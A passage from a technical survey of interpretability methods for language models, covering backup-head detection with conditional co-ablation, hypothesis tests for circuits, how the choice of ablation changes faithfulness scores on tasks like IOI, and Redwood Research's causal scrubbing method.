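If they are right, a complete circuit needs these components even to explain the undamaged model, because the components already counteract the answer there. Omitting them would make a circuit look too good, much as omitting the negative name movers does.

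### Conditional Co-Ablation

Gong and colleagues offer a way to find components that self-repair has hidden. The researcher supplies a set *S* of components already known to matter, such as the three name movers. The method, CoAx, then ablates every other head twice, once with *S* working and once with *S* removed, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows:

score of head *u* = (effect of ablating *u* without *S*) − (effect of ablating *u* with *S* present)

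CoAx measures the "effect" as the variance of the change in logits across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities, so an equal shift in every logit counts as no change. Scoring all 141 remaining heads in GPT-2 small takes 284 runs over the set of prompts.

They also prove that measurements on the intact model can be insufficient in principle to detect backup components. Suppose the strength of the right answer is *q* + (1 − *q*)*b*, where *q* is 1 if the main components are working and 0 if they aren't, and *b* is the activity of a backup. When *q* = 1, the strength is 1 for any value of *b*, so ablating the backup has no effect and the gradient with respect to *b* is zero. A head unrelated to the task would give the same results. The backup affects the answer only when *q* = 0, where the strength equals *b*.

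They tested CoAx on the eight known backup heads and scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best method that uses only the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers, without subtracting the earlier effect | 0.758 |
| CoAx | 0.941 |
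| CoAx with the wrong three heads removed | 0.40 |

For the last row, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets at a similar depth to the name movers whose removal did about as much damage. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not only on how much the model's performance drops.

Only eight of the 141 heads are backups, so a method can have a high AUC and still rank false positives near the top. Average precision, which penalizes those errors more heavily, was 0.557 for CoAx and 0.098 for the best method that uses only the intact model. CoAx's top eight heads still helped compensate for the loss of the name movers. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held these eight heads at their normal outputs to prevent compensation, the logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27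 for eight random heads.

Adding the eight heads to a circuit without backups cut its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, slightly better than the documented circuit's 0.30. This version of the score compares how much the circuit and the model each lose when *S* is removed, so it covers only one choice of *K*. A low score also doesn't show by itself that the right heads were found. The ranking that skips the subtraction lowered incompleteness further, to 0.18, even though its AUC was much lower and removing the heads it picked matched removing the real backups less closely.

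The evidence is weaker outside IOI. Across twelve tests on four kinds of mechanism, the CoAx ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12. CoAx also depends on the researcher's starting set, so it can't find the backup of a component that nobody has noticed.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for backups by removing a whole circuit for distinguishing living from non-living things and then searching the rest of the network for another, so it doesn't need to name any main components. In four models, the best replacement had a faithfulness below 0.0005. According to the study, the search could still miss redundancy spread over many connections. Removing a whole circuit also removes anything that a backup shares with it, so the search would miss a head like D in the earlier example.

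### Small circuits in newer studies

Some recent circuits score very well on the simpler pair of tests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* examined how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents near the car *are*". It found circuits using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 new pairs. With the RelP method, a circuit of about 200 of the model's hundreds of thousands of MLP neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Completeness here was measured by removing the whole circuit from the model, so the result doesn't show how the circuit and the model would compare if both lost half of those neurons.

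Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, look more closely at how the two scores diverge. They trained a small model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time, which makes individual neurons much easier to interpret. For each of 16 prompts, they built up a circuit of neurons and tracked the probability of the expected word with only the circuit's neurons running and with those neurons removed. They divided each probability by the one in the intact model, so the ideal ratios are 1 and 0, respectively.

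Korznikov and colleagues found that a median of 12 neurons was enough for the circuit alone to reach a faithfulness of 0.95. For the prompt "She brushed her hair and looked in the", 3 neurons reproduced 96% of the probability of "mirror". Removing those 3 neurons still left 90% of that probability, and removing a 20-neuron circuit left 63%. They conclude that faithfulness saturates before completeness and that redundant pathways support the same word.

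Their results for individual prompts are more varied than that. With "The baby dropped her toy and started to", removing 3 neurons was enough to cut the probability of "cry" by at least 80%, but reproducing the prediction took 15. In Chen and colleagues' terms, "mirror" behaves like an OR gate and "cry" like an AND gate. On 9 of the 16 prompts, the removal ratio fell to 0.2 before the circuit alone reached 0.95. But 0.2 is a more lenient target, and completeness does lag behind faithfulness when both are held to the same standard. With circuits of 20 neurons, 14 of the 16 prompts were within 0.05 of the ideal or above it on faithfulness, but only 4 were within 0.05 of the ideal on removal.

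Closing such gaps can require a much larger circuit. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines how models learn from examples in a prompt. In its experiments, 79 attention heads preserve about 60% of the model's margin for the right answer, and a set of 189 heads does better than the intact model. The paper describes the larger circuit as complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, but no longer sparse.

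### Turning the criteria into statistical tests

None of these scores comes with a natural threshold for success. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues replace them with yes-or-no tests. Each one begins with a null hypothesis, a claim that the researcher accepts unless the data make it implausible:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the model are about equally likely to get the higher score on a random input. The tolerance is 0.1, so the circuit must win between 40% and 60% of the time.
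- Independence: once the circuit is knocked out, the score of what remains is statistically independent of the intact model's score. Any relationship between the two would mean that the rest of the network still carries information about the task.
- Minimality: removing a given connection from the circuit changes its score more than removing an irrelevant connection would. To find out what an irrelevant connection looks like, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove pieces of them.

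A circuit passes if the test does not reject the null hypothesis, and for minimality this must hold for every connection tested. Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Four came from trained models and two from Tracr, which compiles a program into a transformer's weights, so the true circuit is known.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr: reversing a sequence | pass | pass | pass |
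| Tracr: share of tokens that are "x" | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (naming the next Python argument) | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (completing a span of years) | fail | fail | fail |

The Tracr results show that a correct circuit can pass the tests. The induction and docstring circuits come from very small models. The two circuits from GPT-2 small fail every test, although both are more faithful than most random circuits of up to 90% of the model's size.

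The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model but ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scores far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the rest would therefore pass, while one that always scores slightly lower would fail. A circuit can also pass because the sample is too small to reject equivalence. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

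Their results also cast doubt on the removal test. For the IOI and greater-than circuits, replacing only the circuit's activations with those from a corrupted prompt hurt performance more than replacing activations throughout the model. Setting the activations to zero did not produce this pattern. A large drop in performance after removing a circuit may therefore partly reflect a mismatch between the replaced activations and the unchanged ones.

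The IOI circuit meets Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion but fails Shi and colleagues', largely because the two tests remove components under different conditions. Wang and colleagues let the experimenter disable other heads first, which can reveal a backup head's effect. Shi and colleagues remove one connection from an otherwise working circuit, where a backup has little effect. A circuit that includes backups for completeness is therefore likely to appear non-minimal on their test. Some of its connections may still be unnecessary, since Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness.

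## How the choice of ablation changes the score

The choice of replacement value affects faithfulness scores as strongly as it affected the outcome of Shi and colleagues' removal test. Wang and colleagues gave the IOI circuit a score of 87%. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with other methods that look equally reasonable and got scores above 100% and below 0%.

### Six kinds of replacement value

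| Ablation | What replaces the activation | What follows if the behavior survives |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | The behavior doesn't need the component's output, including any part that is the same on every prompt |
| Mean | The component's average over a set of prompts | The behavior doesn't need the way the output varies across those prompts |
| Resample | The component's activation on another prompt, chosen at random | The behavior is the same whichever prompt the activation comes from |
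| Counterfactual | The component's activation on a matched prompt with the relevant words changed | The behavior doesn't need what the component computes from those words |
| Gaussian noise | The original activation plus random noise | The behavior tolerates a blurred version of the activation |
| Optimal | A constant fitted to do as little damage as possible | Some fixed value works as well as the real activation |

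The terms for types of ablation are not standard. Miller and colleagues also use "resample ablation" for counterfactual ablation, as do Li and Subramani. Wang and colleagues take a mean over counterfactual prompts, which contain three unrelated names.

Zero ablation is the simplest method, but Li and Subramani point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. If a component always adds roughly the same large vector to the residual stream, later layers come to depend on that vector during training, and zeroing the component removes it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes an exception, small models designed so that zero has a special meaning. Their activation function typically sets all but the largest quarter of the values to zero.

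Mean and resample ablation preserve information that is constant across the prompts. In the IOI task, this includes the fact that the next word should be a name. A circuit tested with zero ablation may have to supply that information as well.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call an ablation "total" if the replacement value is independent of the current prompt, as in zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation. Gaussian noise and counterfactual ablation are partial, because the new activation still depends on the original prompt. For example, a counterfactual IOI prompt changes the names but keeps the store and the drink.

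### The case for resampling

Redwood Research prefers resampling because it keeps the activation's usual distribution and removes only its link to the current input. Mean ablation may set the activation to a value that the component never produces. For example, if a neuron's activation is always 1 or −1, its mean might be 0, and training never determined how later layers should respond to 0.

A model's response to mean ablation can make a component look important or harmful when it is neither. Redwood Research imagines a model that predicts a number and happens to give higher answers when one irrelevant module is set to its mean. The module looks important on inputs where the model's predictions tend to be too high, because ablating it makes them worse, but looks harmful on inputs where they are too low, because ablating it seems to improve them.

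Zero and mean ablation can also hide a component that the model does use. In another of Redwood Research's examples, a model trained with dropout normally relies on modules M1 and M2 but uses M3 instead if M2 is ablated. If M2's output averages zero, both zero and mean ablation trigger the switch to M3, so performance barely changes and M2 looks irrelevant. Resampling ablation replaces M2's output with a plausible value from a different input, so the model continues to use M2 and its performance drops.

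The main objection to resampling is that it preserves the distribution of each activation but not the relationships between activations. Li and Janson note that a neuron's value can usually be recovered almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any replacement creates a combination that the model has never encountered. The mismatch is worse when the original prompt and the source of the replacement differ at many token positions. IOI prompts come from several templates, so a resampled activation may come from a sentence with a different structure. Resampling therefore does much more damage on IOI than on the greater-than task, where every prompt has the same template.

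Counterfactual prompts reduce these conflicts, but researchers have to design them for each task, and some tasks have no suitable pairs. For example, adding "not" after "is" in "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position, so a patch would put the activation for "a" where the activation for "city" belongs.

A researcher who resamples several components can take their new values from one prompt or from several. Redwood Research considers both options reasonable and says they test subtly different hypotheses.

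### Deleting information and spoofing it

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement value can hurt performance. Deletion removes information about the current input, while spoofing inserts false information. The false information can make the model treat the input as a different one, or it can contradict the other activations so badly that later layers enter a state they never reached in training.

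They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and depends entirely on one component to tell them apart. Normally it gives the right label a probability of 100%. Without the component's information, the sensible output would be 50% for each label, which gives a loss of 0.69 nats. But if the component's activation comes from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 100%, and the loss is infinite. Everything beyond 0.69 nats is due to spoofing. The shuffled labels in Redwood Research's floor produce a high loss for much the same reason.

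This distinction explains much of the disagreement over resampling. In the example with three modules, Redwood Research treats the drop in performance as valid evidence that the model uses M2. By Li and Janson's standard, most of that drop is spoofing, because the model does almost as well when M2 is missing. Both are right about the model, so the better method depends on the question. Resampling is better for testing a hypothesis that M2 plays no part in the computation. A researcher who wants to know how much performance would be lost without M2 needs to keep spoofing out of the measurement.

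### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's method looks for the constant that does the least damage. Let *M*(*x*) be the model's output on input *x*, and let *M*(*x*, *a*) be its output when component *A*'s activation is set to *a*. Let *L* measure the difference between two outputs, here as a KL divergence. The average damage from using the fixed value *a* is

*g*(*a*) = average over *x* in *D* of *L*(*M*(*x*, *a*), *M*(*x*))

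The optimal constant *a*\* minimizes *g*, and the optimal loss gap is *g*(*a*\*). No formula gives *a*\* directly, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

No total ablation can have a smaller loss gap than always using *a*\* as the replacement value. In a total ablation, the replacement values don't depend on the current input *x*. For example, zero ablation always uses 0, and resampling draws at random from the activations on other prompts. The ablation's loss gap is therefore the average of *g*(*a*) over the values it uses. Since *g*(*a*) is never smaller than *g*(*a*\*), the average can't be smaller either.

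For example, suppose resampling is equally likely to choose each of three values, which raise the loss by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 nats. Its loss gap is the average, 0.5. Always using the first value would give a gap of 0.2, so the optimal constant has a gap of at most 0.2. This argument does not extend to counterfactual ablation, because its replacement value depends on the prompt and may contain useful information about it.

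Li and Janson compared the methods on the IOI task by ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers individually:

| Ablation | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
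| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" argues that any damage above the optimal gap must be spoofing, because the optimal constant does less damage even though it contains no information about the input. On that reading, for the median component, spoofing accounts for about two-thirds of the mean-ablation gap and nearly nine-tenths of the zero-ablation gap.

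Optimal and counterfactual ablation give nearly the same gap for the median component, but the average gap under optimal ablation is only 12% of the average under counterfactual ablation. The two methods must therefore give very different gaps for some of the components that do the most damage when ablated.

The choice of ablation can also greatly change how much of the behavior a whole circuit with a given number of connections appears to explain. Li and Janson searched for IOI circuits with 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections, running a separate search for each kind of ablation. The loss gap with optimal ablation was 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling.

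### Can a fitted constant flatter a circuit?

An optimal constant can contain information about the task, even though it contains none about the current prompt. Suppose the right answer to 90% of a task's questions is "yes". A constant that pushes the output toward "yes" would match much of the model's behavior even if the circuit contributed nothing. A mean could do this too, but fitting favors such values. The risk grows when researchers choose the circuit and the constants together, as Li and Janson do, because the optimization then adjusts both to lower the same loss.

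Li and Janson acknowledge that a fitted constant might activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks because a model would waste capacity by keeping many dormant mechanisms. The backup heads in GPT-2 small weaken that argument, since fitting could find values that make the backups contribute more to the output. Li and Janson fit one constant for each component, and note that fitting one for each connection might add to the model's computational capacity.

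Li and Janson also support their method, optimal ablation, by comparing hand-built circuits with the best circuits found under each ablation method. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size has a loss gap 29% lower than the hand-built IOI circuit's and 42% lower than the hand-built greater-than circuit's. With the other methods, circuits smaller than the hand-built ones have gaps 84–85% lower on IOI and 70–84% lower on greater-than. Li and Janson consider the optimal ablation result more believable because researchers built the circuits through careful analysis. Their argument assumes that the hand-built circuits are nearly right, but both failed all three of Shi and colleagues' tests.

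Li and Janson's experiment on factual recall is more reassuring. In it, GPT-2 XL completes prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". Earlier researchers removed information about the subject by adding Gaussian noise to its tokens, then restored parts of the network to see which ones brought back the answer. Li and Janson instead replaced the subject with a constant, which they fitted on 60% of the prompts and tested on the other 40%. The constant lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 8.7%, while noise lowered it to 12.3%.

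With constants that Li and Janson had fitted to maximize recovery, restoring attention layers 30–34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. The highest recovery for any five attention layers under noise was 20.2%. Around layers 15–23, which seem to contribute little, average recovery was 1.7% with the constants and 7.0% with noise. The low recovery with constants in these middle layers suggests that fitting does not create large effects everywhere.

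To test directly whether the fitted constants inflate a circuit's score, one could also fit constants for random circuits of the same size and compare all the circuits on new prompts. If the random circuits also scored well, the constants would account for much of the score.

### How far the IOI score moves

The replacement value is only one of six choices that Miller and colleagues identify in a circuit experiment:

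- how finely to divide the network, for instance into heads or neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output
- which replacement value to use
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or its complement

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same set of choices.

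Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes only what one later component receives. Suppose a circuit contains heads A, B and C, and the hypothesis is that A affects the answer only through B. If every node outside the circuit is ablated, A can still influence C directly, but ablating every edge outside the circuit blocks that influence. Wang and colleagues specified edges in their hypothesis but tested it by ablating nodes. Path ablation is even more specific, but it is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

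The score can also depend on whether the researcher restores clean activations inside the circuit or corrupts the edges outside it. If the researcher runs a corrupted prompt and restores the circuit's clean activations, clean information can leave the circuit and reach the answer through other connections. Running the clean prompt and corrupting every edge outside the circuit prevents this.

Miller and colleagues varied these choices for the IOI circuit. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. When they ablated edges and respected the token positions in the hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%. This is worrying because this version of the test is the closest to what Wang and colleagues proposed. Ablating at all token positions lowered the score. Replacing mean activations with activations from individual three-name prompts also lowered it, although this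 effect was statistically clear only for nodes. Computing the mean over more prompts raised the score.

The score also depends on how results are averaged across prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences for the circuit and for the model, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. A researcher could instead calculate a percentage for each prompt and average those. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. The individual percentages are 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Miller and colleagues also got much higher scores on the real data when they averaged percentages. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points.

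Two other circuits are similarly sensitive to the choice of ablation. In a small model that completes Python documentation, edge ablation gave much better results with mean activations than with activations from a corrupted prompt. The other circuit is from Pythia 2.8B, which is asked which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model gave an accuracy of about 33%, the same as guessing. Using activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport gave 0%, because those activations point to a specific wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0%. This is spoofing in Li and Janson's sense, and it changes the floor (the fully ablated model's score) as well as the circuit's score. The circuit's 0% does not refute the original study, which aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a full circuit.

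### One model with two correct circuits

These results could mean that the IOI circuit is flawed and that each method exposes a different flaw. To rule out that explanation, Miller and colleagues used models compiled with Tracr, where researchers know exactly how the network works.

The X-Proportion model reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For *y, x, z, x, w*, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. An MLP layer marks each "x", and an attention head averages the marks up to the current position. The head also has a direct connection from the input, which it uses only to get the position of each letter.

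Zero ablation of the direct connection destroys the position information, so the model fails and a correct circuit must include the connection. Replacing the activations with those from another sequence changes nothing, because the third letter of any sequence is still in position 3. With this ablation, a correct circuit can leave the connection out. Both circuits are correct, and they differ only in whether keeping track of position counts as part of the task.

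The choice of ablation had already affected an evaluation of automated methods for finding circuits. Conmy and colleagues tested three methods that used or approximated replacement with activations from other inputs, but scored them against the circuit that is correct under zero ablation. None of the methods fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and scored all three against the circuit that is correct under replacement. All three recovered it perfectly.

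### A circuit for in-context learning

The replacement value can have just as large an effect in a newer and bigger model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, by Andrew Gao and William Gao, examines how language models learn arbitrary labels from a prompt. The prompt might pair complaints with "bar" and compliments with "foo", then give a new sentence for the model to label. Gao and Gao measure the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other.

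The study's main faithfulness test on Qwen3-4B kept a set of named heads and replaced the output of every other attention head at the last token. All earlier tokens ran as usual, so the test covers how the model retrieves a label from the examples but not how it stores the examples. In the table, "matched" means the replacement came from a different prompt with the same pair of labels. The margins are in nats, and the matched ones are calculated from the changes the study reports.

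| Heads kept | Replacement | Rare-word labels | Symbol labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (intact model) | None | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| 67 named heads | Mean over natural text | −0.79 | −0.88 |
| Random set of the same size | Mean over natural text | −0.83 | −0.79 |
| No heads | Mean over natural text | −0.82 | −0.81 |
| 79 named heads | Matched | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Random set of about the same size | Matched | 0.16 | −0.10 |
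| No heads | Matched | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| 189 named heads | Matched | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| Random set of the same size | Matched | 0.16 | −0.09 |

When the other heads' outputs were replaced with their means over natural text, keeping the named heads did no better than keeping random heads or none. Gao and Gao explain that these means were 2.5 times as far from the heads' usual outputs as means taken over the task prompts. Replacing the outputs of about a thousand heads with such values put the last token's residual stream in a state unlike any the later layers had received before, and the test no longer separated good sets of heads from bad ones.

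With matched replacements, the 79 heads clearly outperformed random ones. Gao and Gao report about 60% of the margin for them. The exact figures are 59% for rare words and 49% for symbols when the replacement comes from a matched prompt, and 77% and 60% when it is an average over matched prompts.

The 189-head set more than doubles the intact margin. Gao and Gao argue that the set is complete because removing the remaining heads in the relevant layers no longer hurts performance. But many of the omitted heads are "brakes", which normally hold the margin down, so the set does well at the task but matches the model poorly. Even the random set is closer to the intact margin, falling short by 0.98 nats on rare words and 0.64 on symbols, while the 189-head set overshoots by 1.26 and 0.89.

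Gao and Gao also report a mistake in an earlier version of their control. Their data listed each prompt several times in a row with different labels, and they took replacement activations from the next prompt in the list. For some prompts, the next one had the same sentences with the two labels swapped, so the replacements supported the wrong answer. For others, it had the same sentences with a new pair of labels, so the replacements could only help. After they matched the labels properly, the result for the same 79-head circuit on symbol labels went from 0.49 nats above the intact model to 0.28 below it. Results for two other models rose, and one conclusion reversed.

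Resampling can lower a circuit's score more than mean ablation does, even when the resampled prompt is correctly matched. When the labels were meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food", circuits scored 0.5–0.9 nats lower with resampling than with means. The resampled prompt has the opposite answer about half the time, which causes damage only if the omitted heads carry evidence about the answer, as they did here. The extra damage is spoofing, but it also revealed that heads outside the circuits were involved, and a head-by-head search then found many of them.

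In the study, removing any single head from Qwen3-4B lowered the margin by at most 0.14 nats. Removing 20 of the "reader" heads, which retrieve the labels, lowered it by 0.74 nats, whereas removing 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. This finding on minimality differs from the usual picture of a small circuit with essential parts, partly because no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads if it comes from such direct contributions.

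Limited output is only part of the reason. When Gao and Gao removed 17 of the readers and amplified the other three fourfold, they recovered only about half of the lost margin on rare words and less on symbols. The missing heads must have carried information that the other three lacked. Gao and Gao did not run Wang and colleagues' minimality test, which allows other heads to be removed first. They have therefore shown that no single head is essential in the intact model, but not that any head is superfluous.

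### Is there a right ablation?

Li and Janson argue that only optimal ablation measures how well the model could have done without a component. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation helps define the task. They recommend zero ablation if an IOI circuit should include the mechanism for deciding that a name comes next, and mean ablation if it should cover only the choice between names.

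These positions are compatible because Li and Janson's proof applies to a given set of prompts and a given loss. It shows that their constant is the best one for that choice, but it can't show which prompts or loss a researcher should use. A constant fitted to IOI prompts can still preserve the information that a name comes next, just as a mean does. Optimal ablation therefore settles the choice of replacement value only for a researcher who has already defined the task and wants to measure how much a component contributes to performance.

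Some ablation choices follow from the hypothesis. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit made of edges by ablating edges, and one that names token positions by ablating at those positions. For other choices, trying more than one ablation can show whether a result depends on the ablation used. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for backup heads with four replacement values. CoAx had an AUC between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four, while the AUC from ranking heads by the effect of ablating them individually ranged from 0.603 with zeros to 0.753 with means.

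In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) score each set of attention heads on two interventions. They study how Pythia-410M's preference between two words changes when a long string contains 150 copies of one symbol instead of 50. Zeroing the chosen heads measures how much of this change disappears, and patching in averages from the other condition measures how much of it the heads can produce. For one arrangement of the symbols, a single head scored 91% on zeroing and 97% on patching, but for another, 12 heads scored only 66% and 76%. They use both scores because zeroing may simply disrupt the model, while patching can change the answer even when other components could do the same job.

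A second test, removing the chosen heads instead of keeping them, can also expose a misleadingly good result. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports that in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, keeping only a comparison set of heads and replacing all others with zeros often preserved more accuracy than keeping only the proposed circuit. But removing the comparison set did much less damage than removing the circuit. The comparison set's high score may have come from redundancy, or from removing other heads that interfered with the task.

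To interpret a faithfulness score, a reader needs to know:

- the behavior, the prompts, the floor, and whether the researchers averaged before or after dividing
- where the replacement values came from, how many prompts went into any average, and how those prompts were matched to the originals
- for fitted constants, how many there were and whether the test used new prompts
- whether the experiment ablated nodes or edges, at which token positions, in which direction, and inside or outside the circuit
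- which parts of the network ran untouched, such as the MLP layers or earlier tokens
- how a random set of the same size, and an empty set, scored under the same ablation

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* applies mean ablation to every circuit it evaluates, including circuits made of edges, and measures each score relative to a fully ablated model. Comparing a circuit with random sets is especially important if the circuit scores badly, as Gao and Gao's 67 heads did when the ablation used means from natural text.

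## Causal scrubbing

The ablation tests described so far check which components matter, but not what those components compute. If researchers think a head detects repeated names but it actually detects repeated words of any kind, their mistake doesn't change the score of a circuit that contains the head. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also swaps activations inside the circuit wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap should make no difference.

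### Two graphs and a map

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing has three parts:

- The model's graph, *G*, contains the steps of the model's computation, from the input to the loss or whatever other quantity the researchers want to explain.
- The interpretation graph, *I*, is usually much smaller, and its nodes are features that people can understand, such as "the first number is greater than 3".
- The map, *c*, pairs each node of *I* with its own node of *G*. If one node feeds into another in *I*, their counterparts in *G* must be connected in the same way.

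Under the hypothesis, any node of *G* without a counterpart in *I* is unimportant. The map implies only that two inputs with the same value for a feature have interchangeable activations at the corresponding node. It does not specify how those activations encode the feature.

Researchers can rewrite *G* as long as it still computes the same output for every input in the dataset. For instance, they can merge several heads into one node, or write an activation as a predicted value plus an error and claim that only the predicted value matters. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues allow these rewrites in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, but consider them one of the method's biggest theoretical problems.

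### A worked example

In Redwood Research's toy example, each input has three numbers and a true-or-false label. Nodes A, B and C read the numbers, and node D combines their outputs to predict the label. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether at least one of them is. Under this hypothesis, node C and the third number don't matter.

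Suppose an experimenter runs the model on (5, 6, 7, True) and wants to borrow parts of its run on (8, 0, 4, True). The hypothesis has these implications:

| Part to replace | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of A | Yes | 5 and 8 are both greater than 3 |
| Activation of B | No | 6 is greater than 3, but 0 is not |
| Activation of D | Yes | Both inputs have at least one number greater than 3 in the first two places |
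| Activation of C | Yes, from any input | C is unimportant |
| Second and third numbers, as read by A | Yes, from any input | Only the first number matters to A |
| First and third numbers, as read by B | Yes, from any input | Only the second number matters to B |

The experimenter can make several swaps in one run by giving each path through the model its own copy of the input. A can then receive (5, 0, 4) while B receives (8, 6, 4).

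The causal scrubbing algorithm makes as many of these swaps as it can, working backward from the output:

1. Choose a random reference input and keep its label for calculating the loss.
2. For each important node that feeds into the current node, choose a random input that gives the node's feature the same value as the current reference does. Use this input as the new reference for everything upstream of that node.
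3. For all the unimportant nodes that feed into the current node, take the activations from one random input.
4. Continue until every path reaches the input, then run the model forward on the chosen values.

If the reference is (5, 6, 7, True), the algorithm might choose (8, 0, 4) as the new reference for D, because at least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3. A must then receive a first number greater than 3, such as 9, and B must receive a second number that is not greater than 3, such as 2. Everything else comes from random inputs. The first two numbers were both greater than 3 in the original input, but now only the first one is. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still predict "True" as well as it did before.

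The experimenter repeats this many times and compares the results with the intact model:

mismatch = |average behavior after scrubbing − average behavior of the intact model|

Redwood Research proves that the algorithm makes the inputs as random as possible while each node of the interpretation still receives its usual combinations of values. The swaps therefore remove every relationship between the inputs to different paths except those that are necessary under the hypothesis.

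### Specific hypotheses are harder to pass

A narrower claim about what a component computes permits more swaps. Suppose the interpretation of the toy model had only one node, for D. The experimenter could replace D's activation with one from another input that has the same answer, but could not combine A's activation from one input with B's from another. Adding nodes for A and B permits that combination. If A also carries information about the second number that D depends on, combining the activations will raise the model's loss.

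A causal scrubbing score means little without some idea of how specific the hypothesis is. Hypotheses range from one that every detail of every activation matters, which permits no swaps, to one that the output has nothing to do with the input, which permits every swap. The first matches the model perfectly but explains nothing. Redwood Research has no settled way to measure specificity, although it suggests limiting how much randomness a hypothesis can remove from the swaps.

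### Results on a parenthesis checker

Redwood Research first tested a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. For example, "(()())" is balanced, but "())(" is not, even though it has two parentheses of each kind. The researchers had already studied this model by hand, and they turned their explanation into three claims:

- Claim 1: Three heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind. The third checks that every open parenthesis has a later one to close it.
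- Claim 2: The first two heads use only the information at the start of the string, where an earlier head has recorded what share of the parentheses are open.
- Claim 3: The third head combines separate checks from every position in the string.

Claims 1 and 2 together recovered 88% of the loss, claims 1 and 3 recovered 84%, and all three recovered 72%. The score fell because each added claim permitted more swaps, and a single run of the full hypothesis combined up to 51 different inputs. Redwood Research concluded that the explanation either missed some pathways or described some features slightly inaccurately.

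These percentages use Redwood Research's high floor, the loss with shuffled labels. About 26% of the strings in the dataset are balanced, so predicting a 26% chance of balance for every string gives a loss of 0.57 nats. The fourth column below shows the scores recalculated with that loss as the floor.

| Hypothesis | Loss (nats) | Recovered, from shuffled labels | Recovered, from guessing | Accuracy |
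|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | 0.30 | 93% | 48% | 91% |
| Claims 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% | 8% | 87% |
| Claims 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% | −19% | 88% |
| All three claims | 1.22 | 72% | −113% | 82% |

By this standard, the full explanation does worse than predicting without seeing the string. But the scrubbed model still classifies 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Its loss is high because scrubbing largely preserves the intact model's near-certainty, so each wrong answer adds a lot. The explanation captures part of how the model works, but 72% overstates how much.

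### Results on induction heads

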